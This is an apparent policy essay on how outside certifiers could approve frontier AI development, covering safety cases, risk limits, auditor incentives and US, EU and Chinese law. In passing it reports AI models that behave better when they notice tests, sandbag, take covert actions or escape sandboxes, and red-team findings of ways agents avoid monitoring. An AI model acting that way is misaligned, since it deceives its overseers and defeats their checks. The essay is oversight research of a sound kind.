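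The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. In response, the reviewers cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. These accidents show that a single change approved in the ordinary way can cause enormous damage, which is a good reason to doubt that ordinary oversight is enough. They do not show that a scheming model could do without stealth, because nobody was hiding anything in either case.

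Another objection is that Google's safety case may not hold for future models. The case depends on the model's limited understanding of its situation, which Google wants to improve because this makes its models more useful. Yet the case did not specify what change in the model's behavior would make it invalid.

The review took each reviewer about 13 working days. A full-time team could have finished in under three weeks, so a serious review need not hold up a model for a year. But the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and saw only what it had published. A certifier would also want the missing documents and need time to check them.

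### Risk reports and OpenAI's guidelines

Anthropic has published risk reports instead. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage rated the risk that its models, acting on their own, would contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed, but disputed parts of the reasoning. A risk report contains much of the information a certifier needs, but the certifier also needs an acceptance criterion to decide whether a very low risk is low enough.

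OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

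OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Staff look for training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and test the sandbox continually. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

The guidelines also require a colleague to look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then decide whether the run may proceed, and any of them can veto it. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, a plan for pausing all related runs takes effect immediately. By November, OpenAI was describing separate safeguards for research,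 internal use and release.

This is a large step for a company that let its July test run after earlier escapes. It applies to training and testing, where the danger arose, whereas most academic work on AI safety cases has focused on deployment. But the executives who hold the vetoes also want the model, and a dissenting report depends on its author being willing to dissent. Jasmine Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's safety cases program, is one of the three dismissed employees. The three say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are hardly neutral, and they acknowledge that other accounts are circulating.

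David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If he is right, a requirement to write safety cases could produce more documents without making the company more careful.

### Why good test results may mislead

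AI models increasingly recognize tests, and OpenAI tells staff in its guidelines to watch for models that change their behavior when they notice a test. A model might behave well because it is trustworthy or because it has noticed the test, and the results could look the same. It might also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Training the model on the test tasks should make this harder. Researchers can also study the model's internal workings, but they do not yet understand them well enough to replace behavioral tests.

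In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert action before it acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike those used in training, which shows that the training carried over to some new situations. But the researchers found that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, and that the training made o3 more likely to believe it was being tested. They could not rule out that this effect explained part of the improvement. The developer in the example would face the same uncertainty about its first claim.

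Alignment training can also generalize poorly or in unintended ways. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Nobody had trained it to give such answers, and a developer that tested only its coding would have missed them.

Clymer and colleagues describe two versions of this difficulty. The first is distribution shift, in which the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For example, millions of users will try harder to get around a model's guardrails than a small test team can. The second is black swans, which are inputs too rare to come up in testing but dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in use. More testing helps with ordinary rare errors, but it helps less if the model behaves badly only when it has a real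 opportunity.

Developers also lack failure statistics for the most serious events. They can count failed coding tasks and sandbox escapes, but no AI system has caused a catastrophe on the scale that Buhl and colleagues use as their illustration. As with aircraft, testing alone could not confirm that the chance of such a catastrophe is below one in 10 million per year. Developers also cannot calculate that chance, because they have no known failure rates for a model's intentions.

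### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod crash

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away contrary evidence. She thinks engineers find more problems when they set out to show that a system is unsafe.

The most damaging example is the safety case that BAE Systems finished in 2005 for the Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the most important dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified"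 when it presented the work as complete. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An independent adviser had approved the work without properly checking it.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the danger. Clymer and colleagues suggest adding a separate risk case alongside the safety case, so that the AI system is in effect on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But OpenAI's dissenting report serves much the same purpose as a risk case, and it seems a sensible response to Leveson's criticism.

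Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object instead that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests only confirm this. AI researchers often rely on tests of a finished model, and argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues say developers should start the case before training and keep a log of hazards and what they did about each one. In their example, the developer has to show what it did about each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards.

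They use this to answer Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. This is a fair answer to Greenblatt, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson, because a team can collect evidence selectively for years. A better safeguard is to have outside reviewers build a case against the system, as Google DeepMind's outside reviewers did.

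Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety case used to show that the writers understood the system. Now an AI model can write much of it, and competition leaves people less time to read it. They propose that decision-makers should have to show that they can explain the case, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they do not understand. An oral examination of an executive would at least be harder to fake than a long written report. The researchers have worked out how to apply their proposal to an imaginary robotics company but have not yet tested any real decision-makers.

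### A risk limit of 1% a month

A certifier also needs to know how much risk to accept. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe to, for example, 1% a month. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access that employees have. Each would estimate the risk from a company's planned work over a coming period, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below the limit.

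The group arrived at 1% by working backwards from an example. It supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts at virtually everything. Racing through this period would carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation based on safety cases might cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1% risk, the total is

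1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42, or about 42%

Other limits give very different totals.

| Monthly limit for each company | Total risk over 54 company-months |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 75% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 0.2% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 1% |

The AI Futures Project calls its limit "enormously high". The limit is about 11% a year for each company, which is more than a million times Buhl and colleagues' illustrative figure and applies to a much worse event. Carlsmith would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by at most one percentage point. A company at the limit would add that much risk in a month. The AI Futures Project chose the number because it might be achievable under pressure from China, and it warns that even 1% could be extremely difficult to meet.

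A limit on risk would reward companies for making their systems safer instead of simply slowing down. A company could stay below the limit by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. The company would probably also need a plan for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected. A limit on computing power would give it much less reason to do any of this.

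However, a monthly limit does not cap the total risk. If regulation stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies would have 90 company-months, and at 1% each the total risk would rise to about 60%. To keep it at 40%, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to about 0.57%. It would do better to set a total for the whole period and divide it up, allowing more risk in the months when risk is hardest to avoid.

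The calculation also assumes that the companies' risks are independent. If all three relied on the same flawed safety method and could only fail together, the total risk over 18 months would be 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. So even if every monthly estimate were correct, the real figure could be anywhere between 17% and 42%.

### Whether anyone can estimate the risk

Nobody can check an estimate of a 1% monthly takeover risk per company against experience. To be 95% confident that the true risk was below 1%, assessors would need to see about 300 company-months without a takeover, which would take three companies more than eight years. A single takeover might also leave no chance to correct the estimate. If the risk were 1%, three companies would have a 58% chance of getting through 18 months without a takeover, so doing so would be weak evidence that the risk was lower.

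Experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

With disagreement this large, the choice of assessors could decide the result. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2.9%. The average is 1.1%, so the company has to stop. If the government replaces the third assessor with someone who agrees with the second, the average falls to about 0.23% and the company passes easily. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would pressure the assessors and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgment was biased. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical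 measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigor.

Assessors estimating the risk of an AI takeover would also have to agree on what counts as one. The threshold might be the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data center, or it might be the death of a billion people. The AI Futures Project prefers an early threshold because governments may be powerless by the later one, but it admits that early thresholds are still somewhat vague. METR's Frontier Risk Report, based on information that several companies shared, avoided the problem by giving no numerical estimates.

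A certifier could rely more on the measurable parts of the risk. It could require that a skilled red team try and fail to break the safeguards a set number of times, and refuse permission while any recent sandbox escape remained unexplained. It could also ask assessors which of two plans is riskier, which they can often answer without agreeing on the overall danger. Estimates of the total risk would still help show where assessors disagree, but a company should not be able to pass just because the average estimate is favorable.

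For the most capable systems, this may mean that no developer can write an adequate safety case for some time. Buhl and colleagues accept this and argue that developers should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system until they can write one. Opponents of approval laws could reasonably call that a ban with no end date. Whether it is justified depends on how dangerous the systems are, which the assessors cannot determine.

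## Whether outside certifiers can be competent and independent

Nobody can directly measure the total risk from a frontier developer, so a review's result depends heavily on who carries it out. A certifier that wants the developer's business has a reason to be lenient, and even an honest one may approve something dangerous if it sees only what the developer chooses to show.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

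Some of the best evidence on how to pay certifiers comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the state regulator.

The system failed even though its rules already included safeguards against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

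Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a two-year trial, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
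- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Among the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Plants under the new system cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from honest reports.

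Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the trial, so better incentives changed the behavior of the same firms. This is encouraging for AI, because any certifier will have to draw on a small group of experts, many of whom already know the companies well.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Repeat measurements do little if the plant still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. Without repeat measurements, the auditor can collect a higher fee and still take a bribe. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

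The Gujarat method only partly suits AI. A second team can repeat a test of a model's hacking ability, much as a college can repeat a pollution reading. If a certifier has falsified five of the 50 test results behind a certificate, a second team that repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, has about a 69% chance of catching at least one false result. But nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance that AI takes over. A bonus for accuracy could therefore reward honest test results, but not a sound overall judgment.

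### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest in a much richer industry. A bank that bundled mortgages into securities paid an agency to rate them, and could approach several and hire the one that offered the best rating. Regulations encouraged or required many investors to hold highly rated securities, so they wanted a high rating whether or not it was accurate. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

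The credit rating agencies may have misjudged the housing market, as many bankers did. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest the agencies' conflict of interest mattered too. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

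The first study is especially worrying for AI because the agency employed people who could see the problem, but the clients got the other team's rating. An AI certifier could likewise hire excellent researchers and still approve unsafe models.

Governments did little about this after the crisis. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge for their reviews upfront, so that they would be paid even if the bank then chose a rival. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities, but the final law required a study of the idea instead, and regulators never adopted the plan. By then the agencies had a profitable business to defend. AI certifiers don't have one yet, so lawmakers would find it easier to decide at the start who appoints them.

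*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and calls for urgent research on other ways to pay auditors. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their revenue. An AI certifier whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its revenue from each. The certifier could take on other work to reduce their influence, or the government could pay it from a levy on all the developers, so that no developer could withhold the certifier's fee.

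### What outsiders can find

Published documents let outsiders criticize a developer's reasoning but not check its facts. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers, for instance, could not even tell whether the company had relied on its safety case when it deployed the model.

Testers learn more when they can use the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found multiple vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But testers usually see only the model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues report that testers often have just days or a few weeks, face tight limits on queries, and may not know that the company has changed the model during testing. Testers also learn little about other models the company uses internally.

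Some evaluators have had access closer to an employee's. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI by two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when they started. They found this gap within three weeks, and tests of a finished model would not have revealed it. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

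METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on an embedded exercise, METR's own tests and information from several companies. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR needed some knowledge of the companies' private safeguards to judge whether the agents had the opportunity.

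In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators this kind of access continuously. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. A permanent team could notice when a safeguard that worked in March stops working in June. But Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR was careful to say that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

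Without a legal right of access, outside investigators depend on the company's goodwill, even after a serious accident. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI at first planned to give it two days on its premises, then invited it back twice after the data turned out to have gaps.

Deeper access also creates risks. Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for years may start to think like them, and Boeing's in-house reviewers are an example of the serious harm this can cause. A certifier holding every frontier developer's secrets would also be an attractive target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

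Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much confidence they can give:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test a system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spend months gathering direct evidence and repeating the company's tests | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
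| 3 | Monitor all the company's relevant activities for years | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Add tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The two highest levels were not feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. A certifier appointed today could therefore catch carelessness but could not rule out deliberate deception. Harsh penalties for misleading the certifier would help. Lying to federal officials about their official business is already a crime, but Congress might have to extend that law to cover lies to private certifiers.

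### How many evaluators there are

Money should not be the main obstacle. If certification cost $5 million a year per developer, certifying ten developers would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August.

Qualified evaluators are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. METR has since raised about $71 million, so it can afford to grow.

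By a rough calculation, a few hundred people might be just enough for certification. In the earlier example of an approval queue, ten developers had about seven reviews under way at a time. If each review took 15 people, and each developer also had eight embedded evaluators, certification would need about 185 people. That is a large share of the current field, and many people in the field already work for governments or are busy with research that certifiers would rely on.

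Strict conflict-of-interest rules would further shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues propose barring anyone with a direct stake in a developer from leading its audit, but letting them help if they disclose the stake. They would let people who had recently left the developer work on narrow technical questions. They also propose training academics as part-time auditors, which may be the fastest way to find more people with the right technical skills.

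The US government has little capacity of its own to evaluate AI models. Its main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

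CAISI's regular budget is $10 million, though the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at about $15 million by counting a temporary loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration has asked of it would take $84 million. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. At IFP's assumed cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, the regular $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 of them, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing. None of these budgets includes the work of certifying developers.

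CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned after a few months. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments. The halt was not complete, since NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June and newer guidance on handling incidents during AI training. But a public certifier would mostly have to judge American models, and Congress has been asking since August why the reports stopped.

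### Public or private certifiers

In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet those goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would adopt part of this idea by letting the largest developers choose among licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs).

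Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that competition would attract former AI company engineers, insurance experts and veterans of government safety institutes to independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO would want a reputation for good work, and the government could revoke its license for biased or careless work. King also notes that developers would avoid an IVO that was slow or charged more than its rivals.

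That last point is a problem for his argument. The auditors in Gujarat competed on price until many fees no longer covered the work, and the threat of losing their certification did not stop them. Developers that choose their own IVO may well prefer one that is quick, cheap and likely to approve them. Competition should work better if the government assigns the IVOs and gives more work to those whose results others can reproduce.

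*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must at first verify developers' safety itself, because an independent private market for verification does not yet exist and will take time to develop. Under this proposal, the government could later hand the work to private firms it approves, but it should always keep the power to act if they fail.

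A public certifier would not need the developers' business, and using one would avoid making the law depend on firms with no record. But the government has no working certifier either, and a public one might need the president's approval. It would presumably build on CAISI, which is vulnerable to political pressure. ABC News reported in November that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring it more money and attention. Transformer found that CAISI had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's models and delayed GPT-5.6, partly because nobody has a legal duty to listen to it.

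Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight of AI. Several of them work for organizations that could become auditors, so they could benefit from this recommendation. They also propose a body to inspect the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up after the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body could pay its staff more than the government does.

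The PCAOB's inspections have exposed bad audits for two decades but have not eliminated them. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined, although they had picked many of those audits because they looked risky. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

In the Gujarat trial, private auditors still did the audits, but the plants no longer chose or paid them. A similar arrangement seems the most practical start for AI. A small public body could assign certifiers, pay them and repeat some of their tests, while private firms and nonprofits did most of the work. This would meet much of ARI's demand without requiring the government to hire hundreds of experts first. The public body would still need enough skilled staff to recognize a bad review and take over from a certifier that failed, which CAISI could not do on its present budget.

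### Rules for appointing and checking certifiers

The evidence most strongly supports taking the choice of certifier away from the developer. The public body would assign one from a licensed pool, at random if several were qualified, and the developer could not dismiss it. A common fund would pay the certifier a fixed fee, set high enough for thorough work. Because there are so few developers and certifiers, a developer could still get to know every firm it might be assigned and offer them other business. The law should ban certifiers from consulting for developers they might review, and require a waiting period before people move between certifiers and developers.

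Rotating auditors has less support. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not prevent false reports, probably because the next auditor also wanted to please the plant. After Enron, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended requiring companies to change accounting firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. An AI certifier might need months to learn how a developer works, so frequent changes would lose scarce expertise. Replacing a third of an embedded team each year would preserve most of that knowledge while limiting how close evaluators get to the developer's staff.

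Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of a certifier's tests, have to be unpredictable. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after it hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Its staff had used the lists to go back and improve the paperwork for those audits. Neither an AI certifier nor the developer should know in advance which tests the second team will repeat.

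Liability is harder to get right. No certifier could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit over one would do little to make it careful and might make it refuse to review the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues also worry that a developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. They favor legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. A dishonest or reckless certifier should lose both that protection and its license. Brundage and colleagues also cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. Adopting the same requirement for AI would cost almost nothing. ARI adds that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits. Such protection would make a lenient certificate even more valuable.

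Most of these rules are untested for AI. Developers still choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms, so nobody knows how assigned certifiers, pooled fees or secret back-checks would work in such a small industry. Evaluators have had employee-like access in a few short, productive trials, but only at companies that agreed to it. There are too few frontier developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but a regulator could still have two certifiers review the same model separately, then compare their conclusions before letting either one's certificate determine whether a developer can proceed.

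## What laws and bills require, and what mandatory certification would add

A certifier can stop a developer only if a law requires the developer to get its approval before continuing. No American or European law does this for frontier AI. China comes closer, because many AI services there need official clearance before the public can use them, but officials look mainly at what a chatbot says.

### The laws already passed

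| Law | Activity covered | Who sets the standard | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly release, with regular reports on internal use | The developer | State officials, from the developer's reports | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The developer, within rules that a state office can write | That office, from the developer's reports | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
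| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | The developer | A third-party auditor | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models on the EU market | The Act in outline, the voluntary Code in detail | The European Commission's AI Office | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly restriction or recall |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could sway opinion | The state | The developer or a hired assessor, then the internet regulator | No public release |

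California adopted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. But they choose the risk thresholds themselves, so a developer can comply fully by following a framework that commits it to little.

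Legislators in both states started with stricter bills. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required annual independent audits. It also would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's cap. New York's legislature first passed a version of RAISE that would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not include that ban.

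New York's law is still somewhat tougher than California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes the Illinois law as the first to require third-party audits.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, on published safety frameworks, in which developers describe their safety practices. This makes compliance easier because developers can reuse most of one document in several places. The consensus does not extend to how safe a model has to be.

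The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect model weights. The Code of Practice explains how to do this, and developers that sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each model around the time of release. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models. It can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they don't need its permission to launch one. Because the duties depend on placing a model on the European market, they may not cover a research model that is used only inside the company.

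In China, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration. In practice, the company launches the service only after officials accept the filing. Unlike the American and European laws, the national standard sets a numerical pass mark. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model that can break out of a sandbox could still pass easily. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

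China's system is therefore a poor guide to preventing loss of control. But it shows that a government can make AI companies wait without ending competition among them, since DeepSeek developed R1 while these rules were in force.

### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that they took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones.

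| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit against it; report on the risks of internal use every three months; register |
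| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are good enough |

Under the revenue tests, a laboratory that spent $10 billion on AI and sold nothing would not count even as a large developer. If it kept its models to itself, rules triggered by a model's release would not cover it either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would, because it depends on spending alone.

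Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would run the system and could raise all these thresholds but not lower them. That seems to be a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may one day be as dangerous as one trained with more is today.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It counts only if the model helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human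 oversight, or evaded control.

Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. Now suppose that a two-month delay would cost $10 billion in lost benefits but cut the chance of disaster to 0.1%. Waiting would prevent $45 billion of expected harm, far more than it would cost. The bill still would not require the delay, because the benefits already exceed the expected harm. Britain's rule for reactors would require it, since operators must adopt each further safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

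The test also gets easier to pass as models become more useful. A developer that expects its model to cure major diseases could justify a very large risk, and the IVO would rely heavily on that developer for information about the benefits. The under secretary could tighten the test somewhat, because the bill requires rules on what an assessment must contain at a minimum.

In other respects the bill goes well beyond the state laws. The IVO could see unredacted documents, question staff and examine systems. It would have to report at least every six months and cover internal use as well as release. But the developer would choose and pay its own IVO, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat and in credit rating.

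The bill gives IVOs one good reason to put their doubts about a model in writing. The under secretary must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. IVOs would have less to fear from the courts. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, so even a reckless IVO might escape liability.

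### An inadequate finding without an emergency

If an IVO concludes that a developer's safeguards are inadequate but sees no imminent danger, it sends its report, with recommended remedies, to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the under secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and must also publish a redacted copy of the report. The under secretary can order another assessment to see whether the developer made the changes.

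This procedure does not stop the developer from training, using or releasing the model. A very large developer risks a fine of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it or publish its report, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer could reply that it will do less than the IVO recommended, pass the IVO's objection to the government and carry on.

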